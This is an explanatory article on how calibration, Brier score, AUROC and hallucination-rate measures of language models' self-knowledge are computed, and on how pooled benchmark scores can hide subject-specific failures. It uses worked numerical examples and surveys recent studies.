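# How average benchmark scores hide subject-specific failures of AI self-knowledge

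## What it means for a model to know what it does not know, and how this is scored

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People ask these models about subjects such as medicine, tax law and history, and wrong answers are usually written as fluently as right ones. Self-knowledge is how well a model's confidence, or its willingness to answer at all, tracks whether its answers are right. The term describes only behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness.

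Researchers mostly measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. When the questions come from many fields, the headline result is an aggregate score, a single number computed over all of them. A hospital or a law firm cares about the model's record in one subject, meaning a field whose questions the tester scores separately. A model's self-knowledge can differ between subjects, just as its knowledge can, but readers need to know what the scores measure before they can see such a difference.

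### Knowledge and self-knowledge

How much a model knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know are separate quantities. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) told models to answer hard factual questions only when confident, since declining was better than being wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku got just 16% of the questions right, but it gave wrong answers to only 26% of the rest. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% right but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. Per hundred questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers and GPT-5 gave about 49. Newer models have since replaced both.

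Rising accuracy is therefore poor evidence of rising self-knowledge. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most recent progress on factual questions came from teaching models more facts, and relatively little from models getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. They also conjecture, with a fair amount of evidence, that the second kind of progress is inherently hard.

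### Where the evidence comes from

To score self-knowledge, a tester must know whether each answer was right and have some sign of how confident the model was in it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three such signs.

The first is built into the way a model works. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer:

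$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

Here $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $q_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$, given the question and the preceding tokens. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 gets a score of 0.72. Multiplying probabilities tends to give longer answers lower scores, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, which here gives about 0.85. The score still applies only to a particular wording, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" can have quite different probabilities even though they mean the same thing.

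Stated confidence is simpler. The tester asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, and the model replies with words or a number. The remaining sign is behaviour, since a model may hedge or abstain (decline to answer or say that it does not know).

These signals can disagree. A model may have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly inflated stated confidence, or the reverse, so a score means little unless the reader knows which signal was used to compute it. Users generally see only the text, so the stated and behavioural signals are what matter to them.

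Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases, but anyone who needs a calibration figure for a given model will probably have to measure it.

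### The measures, worked on one small test

Suppose a model is asked twelve questions. It answers ten, each with a stated confidence, and declines two. This invented example is far too small for a real test, but it shows how each measure works. The last column gives the squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Question | Confidence | Result | Squared error |
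|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.4 | wrong | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.4 | wrong | 0.16 |
| 11 | none | declined | – |
| 12 | none | declined | – |

Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let $N$ be the number of answers, here ten. Six of the ten are correct, so accuracy on the attempted questions is 0.6.

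**Calibration** is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Among all answers given with confidence $p$, a share $p$ should be right:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

The answers at 0.7 come close, with three of four right. The answers at 0.4 do not, since both are wrong.

**Overconfidence** is average confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = 0.72 - 0.60 = 0.12$$

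**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $|B_m|$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With one bin for each confidence level, the gaps are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40, and the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16. This is higher than the overconfidence of 0.12 because the model is slightly underconfident at 0.7, and ECE adds that gap instead of subtracting it.

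ECE also depends on where the tester draws the bins. Putting the 0.9s and the 0.7s into a single bin lowers ECE from 0.16 to 0.12, though the answers are the same. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that such choices can change which of several methods scores best.

The **Brier score** needs no bins. It is the average of the squared errors in the last column, and lower is better:

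$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{1.92}{10} = 0.192$$

For comparison, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25, regardless of how many answers are right. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a model scores best on average when its stated confidence matches its true chance of being right, so it can't gain by overstating or understating that confidence.

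**Confidence AUROC** (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") ignores the numbers themselves and looks only at their order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* explains it as a bet, in a 2026 paper of that title: draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting half:

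$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence in the right answer and $c^{-}$ the confidence in the wrong one. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 pairs, equal confidence in 6 and lower confidence in 3. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75. A value of 1 would mean that every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

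All of these leave out the two questions the model declined. The **hallucination rate**, in the definition that Jackson and colleagues use, counts them:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

where $i$ is the number of wrong answers, $p$ the number of partly right ones and $a$ the number of abstentions. For the twelve questions it is 4/(0 + 4 + 2), or 67%. The denominator is easy to misread. It holds only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so 67% does not mean that two thirds of the answers were wrong (four in ten were). And since a model that declined everything would score a perfect zero, the rate needs accuracy beside it.

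### Calibration and discrimination come apart

Imagine a second model that gives the same ten answers and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every one.

| Measure | First model | Always 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overconfidence | 0.12 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.16 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.192 | 0.240 |
| Confidence AUROC | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The second model has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust because it is the same for right and wrong answers. The model lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures discrimination and ECE measures calibration, and neither can replace the other. For example, halving every confidence the first model gave leaves its AUROC at 0.75 but doubles its ECE to 0.32.

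The Brier score mixes the two properties, and a standard decomposition pulls them apart again. With $w_m$ for the share of answers in bin $m$ and $\bar{y}$ for overall accuracy,

$$\text{BS} = \sum_m w_m(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2 \;-\; \sum_m w_m(\text{acc}_m - \bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

The first term penalizes miscalibration. The second rewards sorting answers into groups with different accuracy, and the third depends only on accuracy. The equation is exact when all the answers in a bin share one confidence, as they do here. For the first model, the score is 0.042 − 0.090 + 0.240 = 0.192. For the constant model, the first two terms are zero, so the score is 0.240.

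*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares a starker pair of models. Model A reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B is right only 80% of the time, but reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE works out to 0.16 and its AUROC to 1. Cacioli considers B's confidence far more useful. This seems correct for anyone who can withhold answers, since withholding those below 90% confidence removes all of B's errors and none of its right answers. No cut-off can separate A's errors from its right answers. But A answers more questions correctly, so someone who must accept every answer should prefer it.

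Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rate AUROC, a measure of discrimination, as less interpretable than calibration and less useful for deployment, while Yona and colleagues recommend putting discrimination first. The answer depends largely on how the confidence is used. A reader who weighs an "80%" against other evidence needs answers with that score to be right about 80% of the time. A system that passes doubtful answers to a person mainly needs those answers to rank below the others. One argument for putting discrimination first is that rescaling can correct confidence that is uniformly too high but cannot separate two answers that received the same score.

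A model with weak discrimination also has to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. The loss is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and becomes negligible only from about 0.95. The results they cite include models as old as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so current models may well score above that range, but the simulated loss at a given AUROC does not depend on the model's age.

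### What researchers have found since 2022

Much of the current work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which the AI company Anthropic studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they could see lettered options. A harder test was whether a model could predict, before proposing any answer, that it would get a question right. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict how often it would succeed. Its predictions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On tasks the training had not covered, AUROC ranged from 0.928 for arithmetic down to 0.606 for guessing the missing last word of a passage. Although the model's ranking of arithmetic questions was excellent, its predicted probabilities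 were still inaccurate. Training on arithmetic as well cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042, while AUROC had little room to rise.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether such a model learns only which questions are hard for everybody. They took two models trained on different data and used trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's predictions were about six percentage points higher on the questions it could answer itself, so they reflected something specific to the model, though not a great deal. The study dealt mainly with models that had not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The assistant versions looked badly overconfident until the researchers rescaled their probabilities.

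In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on metacognition, psychologists' term for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. They conclude that language models are "not yet capable of robust metacognition". Discrimination, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, is generally weak to moderate, and overconfidence is common. Larger models tend to do better, but Liu and colleagues caution that there are few data points on this. Better reasoning does not reliably improve self-knowledge. In one study they cover, long chains of reasoning improved performance but made self-assessment worse, although that study used only digit-manipulation tasks. Liu and colleagues find results hard to compare because experiments differ so much in their tasks, prompts and ways of obtaining confidence.

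The survey had little evidence on whether self-knowledge varies by subject. Its main source was an early version of Cacioli's paper, which tested four small open models. Cacioli has since replaced his measure and corrected an automatic grader that had marked many right answers wrong. After the correction, he still found differences between subjects, but one headline result no longer held, that the models with the most informative confidence were the least accurate.

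## How an average can look sound while one subject fails

Differences between subjects, such as those Cacioli found, can disappear entirely from an aggregate score. This can happen even when the test contains no mistakes, because the arithmetic of pooling hides them. The measure used affects both how this happens and how much a good aggregate score can rule out.

### Errors that cancel out

A hypothetical model answers 1,000 questions, 900 general and 100 about drug doses, with 80% confidence in each answer.

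| Subject | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 900 | 756 | 84% | −4 points |
| Drug dosing | 100 | 44 | 44% | +36 points |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 0 |

Pooled accuracy is exactly 80%, so the ECE is zero. Yet a pharmacist who trusted the 80% would find more than half of the dosing answers wrong. The overconfidence in dosing cancels out in the pooled figure because the general answers are underconfident by 4 points and there are nine times as many of them.

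The general rule follows from the definition of calibration. Let $\pi_k(p)$ be the share of subject $k$ among all answers given with confidence $p$. The chance that such an answer is right is an average of the chances in each subject, with those shares as weights:

$$\Pr(y=1 \mid c=p) = \sum_k \pi_k(p)\,\Pr(y=1 \mid c=p,\ \text{subject } k)$$

The shares add up to 1, so subtracting both sides from $p$ gives

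$$p - \Pr(y=1 \mid c=p) = \sum_k \pi_k(p)\,\bigl[\,p - \Pr(y=1 \mid c=p,\ \text{subject } k)\bigr]$$

The pooled gap between confidence and accuracy is a weighted average of the gaps in each subject. Calibration requires only that this average be zero. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of confidence scores that are systematically too high for academic citations and too low for state capitals. Such scores can still be perfectly calibrated overall.

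ECE averages the errors within each bin before dropping their sign, so opposite errors in the same bin cancel. If the bins stay the same, the pooled ECE can't exceed the average of the subjects' own ECEs, weighted by their numbers of answers. Here that average is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.072, while the pooled ECE is 0. A high pooled ECE therefore means that at least one subject is miscalibrated, but subjects can be badly miscalibrated even when the pooled ECE is low. In this example, the pooled ECE would still be 0 even if all 100 dosing answers were wrong, as long as 800 of the 900 general answers were right.

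The Brier score doesn't expose the problem either. It comes to 0.16, exactly what it would be if the model were right 80% of the time in both subjects. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, explain why, using a decomposition of such scores into three parts:

$$\text{expected score} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

Calibration loss is zero in the example. Irreducible loss is the randomness that even the best forecaster could not remove. Grouping loss arises when answers share a confidence level but differ in their true chances of being right, and for the Brier score it is the variance of those chances. Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate it with a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, although everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another subgroup do. In the dosing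 example, splitting the answers by subject shows a grouping loss of 0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.36² = 0.0144. The true figure may be higher, since the chance of a right answer also varies among dosing questions. The total loss of 0.16 does not show how much of it is grouping loss.

Real models show the same pattern. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small open model that is now old, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. Overall, confidence matched accuracy closely. The match was satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. They estimated the grouping loss at only 0.0021, perhaps because grouping loss is itself an average, to which a small group adds little. The groups were nationalities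 within one kind of question, so a tester who scored "birth dates" as a single subject would also have missed the failure.

There is also evidence that hidden errors can affect a large share of questions. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested twelve models on four datasets and used learned maps of the questions to find regions where the models were over- or underconfident. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset combinations, calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. Those regions held 41% of the test questions on average. In some other combinations the model was overconfident almost everywhere, which an aggregate score does reveal. None of the models was an assistant version, so these proportions may not hold for commercial products.

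Errors can cancel in an average only if a model is overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others, and a broad benchmark is likely to include both. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found more overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on the easiest ones. The models were also overconfident on average, so cancellation between easy and hard subjects will probably be partial more often than complete.

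### Subjects too small to move the total

A hallucination rate can't be negative, so a good subject can't cancel a bad one in the same way. But a pooled rate can still hide a high rate in a small subject. Suppose a model fails to answer 1,000 questions correctly, 50 of them in one small subject and 950 in the others. It guesses wrongly on 80% of the 50 and 10% of the 950, and declines the rest. That makes 40 + 95 = 135 wrong guesses, a pooled hallucination rate of 13.5%. Someone who knew only the pooled rate would expect about 7 wrong guesses among the 50, but there are 40.

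How bad could a subject be, given a pooled rate $h$? Let $s$ be the subject's share of the questions the model missed, $r$ its hallucination rate, and $r'$ the rate across all other subjects. Then

$$h = s\,r + (1-s)\,r'$$

Since $r'$ cannot be below zero, $s\,r$ cannot be more than $h$. And since $r$ is a rate, it cannot exceed 1. Hence

$$r \le \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{h}{s}\right)$$

| Pooled rate | Share 2% | Share 5% | Share 10% | Share 25% |
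|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 4% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 16% |
| 13.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54% |

Each cell gives the highest rate the subject could have. A pooled rate of 13.5% places no limit on the rate for a subject with a tenth of the missed questions.

Social scientists have relied on this reasoning since 1953, when Duncan and Davis used precinct totals to bound how a group of voters could have voted. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) describes these bounds as free of assumptions but relatively wide. It narrows them by about 45% on average, but this requires a statistical model and datasets with an average of more than 5,000 geographic units each. A reader with one headline rate has nothing comparable, but a tester with the individual results can count the failures in each subject.

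The bound matters even for the best current scores. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard for the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, put that rate at 4% in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). A model with a 4% average could still have a rate of 80% in a subject that supplies a twentieth of the missed questions. That would require no wrong guesses in any other subject, which is hard to believe. But if the rate elsewhere were 2%, the subject's rate would still be 42%. These calculations aren't evidence that Gemini 4 Argon has such a subject, but they show that the 4% average can't rule one out.

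This calculation uses the subject's share of the missed questions, which may be quite different from its share of the benchmark. Suppose a model misses 400 of 1,000 questions, and 50 of the 1,000 are in one subject. If the model misses 40 of those 50, the subject's share is 10%, and a pooled rate of 4% caps the subject's rate at 40%. If it misses only 10, the share is 2.5% and there is no cap. The pooled rate therefore limits a subject's rate less when the model misses fewer of that subject's questions.

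Some formal guarantees also allow larger errors in small groups. Multicalibration means calibration within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. Detommaso and colleagues define an approximate version in which a group's squared calibration error can be at most a fixed tolerance divided by the group's share of the data. A group with 5% of the data can have a squared error of up to 20 times the tolerance.

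### Confidence that separates only the subjects

AUROC depends on the order of the confidence scores, so opposite calibration errors cannot cancel in it. But pooling subjects can raise it even when confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers within any of them. Suppose a model gives 100 history answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 90 are right, and 100 tax-law answers at 0.5, of which 50 are right. Each subject's AUROC is 0.5, because all its answers have the same confidence. Pooling gives 140 right and 60 wrong answers, which make 8,400 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 4,500 pairs, and the two tie in 3,400. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is about 0.74.

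| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Confidence in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Tax law | 4,500 | higher |
| History | History | 900 | equal |
| Tax law | Tax law | 2,500 | equal |
| Tax law | History | 500 | lower |

With ties counting half, the pooled AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700)/8,400, or about 0.74. It is above 0.5 only because the model is more confident in the subject where it is more often right. This limited self-knowledge would help someone sorting a mix of history and tax questions, but it would not help a tax lawyer choose which tax answers to check. Calibration does not reveal the problem, because it is perfect in each subject and in the pool.

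Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the example, $\lambda$ is 3,400/8,400, or 0.405, and the AUROC between subjects is 0.9. The formula gives 0.405 × 0.5 + 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.74 again.

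The more subjects a benchmark has, the less the within-subject part counts toward the pooled AUROC. If 20 subjects all have the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong ones, only one pair in 20 has both answers from the same subject. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical machine learning, gives a more detailed version of the formula, which weights each group's own AUROC by its share of the right answers times its share of the wrong ones. A subject with 5% of each therefore has a weight of 0.25%. If its AUROC fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and all other pairs kept their order, the pooled AUROC would fall by less than 0.001. A small subject has much less effect on a pooled AUROC than on a hallucination rate, where its effect is already small.

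Pooling can also make a model look worse than it is. For example, two subjects might have equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the first, the model gives right answers a confidence of 0.9 and wrong answers 0.7. In the second, it gives right answers 0.6 and wrong answers 0.4. Discrimination is perfect within each subject, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.75 because right answers in the second subject rank below wrong answers in the first. That is nearly the same as the score of the history and tax model, which had no discrimination within either subject.

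Bulut found a real case when he reconstructed a published method that uses a model's internal activity in the first few tokens of its reasoning to predict whether its attempt at a problem will succeed. The pooled AUROC was 0.849 after four tokens. When he compared only attempts at the same problem, it was 0.496, which is no better than chance. The early signal apparently reflected little more than how hard the problem was. The groups in this study were single problems, and attempts at one problem differ much less than attempts across a whole subject, so success is harder to predict.

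Larger groups show a milder effect. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, used a benchmark whose four parts differ in whether the questions involve sound, images or both. They asked MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model, how likely its answers were to be right. The resulting confidence had an AUROC of 0.698 on the pooled questions, but 0.656 when averaged over the four parts. Their own method, which scores the model's written reasoning, had 0.650 pooled and 0.660 averaged, so the ranking of the two methods reversed.

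In the same study, using agreement among repeated answers as the measure of confidence gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a pooled AUROC of 0.599, which suggests a weak but usable signal. On the sound-only questions, though, higher agreement went with lower accuracy. That check used only 200 questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But anyone who trusted the pooled figure and kept only the high-agreement answers about sound recordings might have kept the less accurate ones.

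### A better model can lose overall

Comparing two models' scores adds another problem if the models can skip questions. Suppose both take a test of 500 history and 500 tax-law questions, and each answers 500 of the 1,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| History | 95 of 100 right (95%) | 360 of 400 right (90%) |
| Tax law | 240 of 400 right (60%) | 50 of 100 right (50%) |
| All answers | 335 of 500 right (67%) | 410 of 500 right (82%) |

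Model A is more accurate than Model B in both subjects but scores 15 points lower overall, because A answered mostly tax questions, on which both models are less accurate, and B answered mostly history questions. Publishing the number of attempts wouldn't reveal this, since both models attempted half the test.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) explains that each overall rate is an average of the subgroup rates, and the paradox arises because the two averages weight the subgroups differently. It gives the example of early Covid-19 data, in which the share of known cases that died was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. Rates cannot reverse if both sides have the same mix. With equal parts history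 and tax law, A would win by 77.5% to 70%. A reversal is also impossible if A does better in its worst subject than B does in its best.

The encyclopedia also cites simulations in which reversals occur in at most about 3% of cases, so a full reversal should be uncommon. But I would not rely on that figure for models that abstain, because their abstentions determine the mix of questions they answer.

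Models can differ greatly in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents a multiple-choice test of Arctic science in which some questions have no valid option. It reports that ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy on the questions it attempted, 54%, but declined 69% of the test, including 63% of the questions that did have a valid option. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined about 1%. Comparing the two models' accuracy on attempted questions therefore means comparing Astra's answers on about a third of the test with Sol's on nearly all of it. One remedy, used in *I-CALM* (2026), is to ask for a best guess after each abstention. This shows whether the withheld answers would have been wrong and allows every model to be scored on the same questions.

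Overall hallucination rates can reverse how two models rank within each subject, even when the comparison isn't limited to attempted questions, because each model's rate is calculated only over the questions it failed to answer correctly. Suppose model A fails to answer 100 history questions correctly, giving wrong answers to 10% of them, and 400 tax questions, giving wrong answers to 60%. Model B fails to answer 400 history questions correctly, giving wrong answers to 20%, and 100 tax questions, giving wrong answers to 70%. A has the lower rate in both subjects, but its overall rate is 50% and B's is 30%.

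Giving both models the same mix of questions protects only scores that are plain averages over those questions. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) warns that a model with better average performance per sample can do worse on the same metric computed over the whole dataset at once. ECE and AUROC are both computed over the whole set, which is how the two methods in the study by Ghinassi and colleagues could swap ranks on a single benchmark.

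### Calibration is relative to a mix of questions

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's confidence is calibrated only relative to a particular distribution of questions. To prove this, they take a calibrated model and keep only the questions it got wrong. Accuracy is then zero at every confidence level, so the calibration error must be positive.

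That proof is valid but a little too easy, since no one could pick out those questions before seeing the answers. Their broader claim, that a split by topic or difficulty can also reveal miscalibration, is the one that matters in practice, and the dosing example bears it out. If dosing makes up a share $w$ of the questions, the pooled overconfidence is

$$0.80 - \bigl[0.84\,(1-w) + 0.44\,w\bigr] = 0.40\,w - 0.04$$

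This is zero only when $w$ is 10%, which happens to be the mix in the test. At 50% the same model, giving the same answers, is overconfident by 16 points, and in a service that handles only dosing it is overconfident by 36.

Multicalibration removes this dependence on the weights for the groups it covers. If confidence matches accuracy at every confidence level in every subject, all the gaps in the weighted average are zero, so the average is zero whatever the weights. Multicalibration does not guarantee this if the questions change within a subject, for instance if a hospital's dosing questions are harder than the benchmark's.

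The mix of subjects in a benchmark often reflects which questions were available, and changing it can change the result. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, examined 19 benchmarks and removed questions from overrepresented subfields. Aggregate scores shifted substantially on benchmarks where performance was uneven across subfields and stayed comparatively stable on the others. The mix can also determine which model looks better. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that in 29.5% of model pairs, the model that ranks higher in science ranks lower in the art and sports category. Among pairs whose overall scores were within 5 percentage points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the median gap in their subject profiles was 4.70. Both studies measured accuracy, so they show how much the mix can affect scores for knowledge but only suggest a similar effect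 for self-knowledge.

### When an aggregate is enough

An aggregate is adequate when the model will face the same mix of questions in use as in the test, and errors cost the same in every subject. To see why, let $w_k$ be the share of subject $k$ in use, $e_k$ the share of its questions that get a wrong answer, and $L_k$ the cost of each wrong answer. The expected cost per question is

$$\sum_k w_k\,e_k\,L_k$$

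If every $L_k$ equals the same loss $L$, and the subject shares match those in the test, the expected loss is $L$ times the pooled rate of wrong answers. Knowing the rate in each subject would not change the forecast. The user's questions must also match the test's in difficulty within each subject, and for AUROC the user must also rank answers from all the subjects together.

Even when the mix of subjects is right, the shortcut fails if wrong answers do more harm in some subjects than in others. In the earlier example, 40 of the 135 wrong guesses, or about 30%, came from the small subject. If each of those does ten times as much harm as a wrong guess elsewhere, the small subject accounts for 400 of 495 units of harm, or about 81%.

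The right mix of subjects also depends on who is asking the questions. If a benchmark closely matches the total traffic of a company's general chatbot, the aggregate score will predict the chatbot's overall number of wrong answers. But a pharmacist who uses the chatbot only to check doses needs the score for that subject.

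## Evidence from general-knowledge tests that self-knowledge differs by subject

Tests that score each subject separately are needed to show that real models have weak subjects, because arithmetic can show only that an average might hide one. In the broadest test below, which covered 33 models, confidence was most informative on professional subjects such as law and medicine, where a cautious user might have expected problems.

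### Thirty-three models on one multiple-choice test

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. Cacioli sorted 56 of the subjects into six groups and drew 250 questions from each, for a total of 1,500. Each question began a new conversation, in which the model had to reply with a letter from A to D and a confidence from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certainty). The models included eight Claude models from Anthropic, seven Gemini models from Google, five models from OpenAI, and open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Some runs stopped early, and Cacioli discarded about a thousand confidence values that his software had filled in, which left 46,157 answers.

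For each model and group he computed confidence AUROC.

| Subject group | Mean AUROC | Models for which it was best | Models for which it was worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence about 75% of the time on applied questions and about 66% of the time on formal reasoning. After a correction for testing all 15 pairs of groups, the applied group was reliably ahead of humanities, social and moral questions, science, and formal reasoning. Its lead over factual recall could be due to chance, as could every difference among the other five groups, so the results don't support a full ranking of the six.

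Applied questions were also the ones the models got wrong most often, with a mean accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 92.2% in humanities, the easiest group. Yet the applied group did not rank last for how informative the models' confidence was, as it should have if confidence simply became less informative as questions got harder. Within individual models, accuracy and AUROC were essentially unrelated across the groups (a correlation of 0.01). Cacioli points out that this rules out only a steady relationship between the two. The choice of questions could still matter in other ways, for instance if one group has more questions that look easier than they are.

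The 0.750 is a pooled score for law, medicine, accounting and other applied subjects, so it isn't the score for law alone. Pooling by itself can raise AUROC, as it did in the invented example of history and tax law. It may have raised the applied group's score too, since in Cacioli's own check the applied subjects, taken one at a time, did not rank significantly above the science and formal ones. AUROC also does not measure calibration, so a lawyer can't learn from the Atlas how far to trust a model's stated 90% confidence.

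The prompt may have put formal reasoning at a disadvantage. It asked for a letter and a number without encouraging models to write out their steps, which makes mathematics and logic harder. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, got 132 of the 250 formal questions wrong. But two models built to reason before they answer showed the same gap. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.843 on applied questions and 0.745 on formal ones, and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking had 0.726 and 0.644. They made only 13 and 8 errors on the formal questions, so this is weak evidence that the prompt did not cause the gap.

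### Reading the profile of a single model

Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, had the widest spread across subjects in the Atlas. Its AUROC was 0.712 over all questions, 0.889 on applied ones and 0.485 on natural science. On natural science, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and someone who saw only the overall score would not know this.

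The run stopped early, however, and the science score is based on 171 answers, only seven of them wrong. Cacioli gives a 95% interval of 0.470 to 0.497 for that score and concludes that the gap between science and applied questions is not sampling noise. The interval is probably too narrow, because he calculated it by repeatedly resampling the answers, which can only reuse the seven errors the model happened to make. A score of 0.485 results if the model gave the same top confidence to all seven wrong answers and all but five of the 164 right ones. If just one of the seven had come with low confidence, the score would have been about 0.56. This model also had the widest spread of the 33, and chance tends to exaggerate the most extreme case. The figures are consistent with a model that was equally sure of almost every science answer in this sample, right or wrong, but seven errors are too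 few to show that it always behaves this way.

Cacioli warns against relying on any single model's profile. When he randomly split the questions in half, a model's profile across the six groups in one half barely predicted its profile in the other (the median correlation was 0.16).

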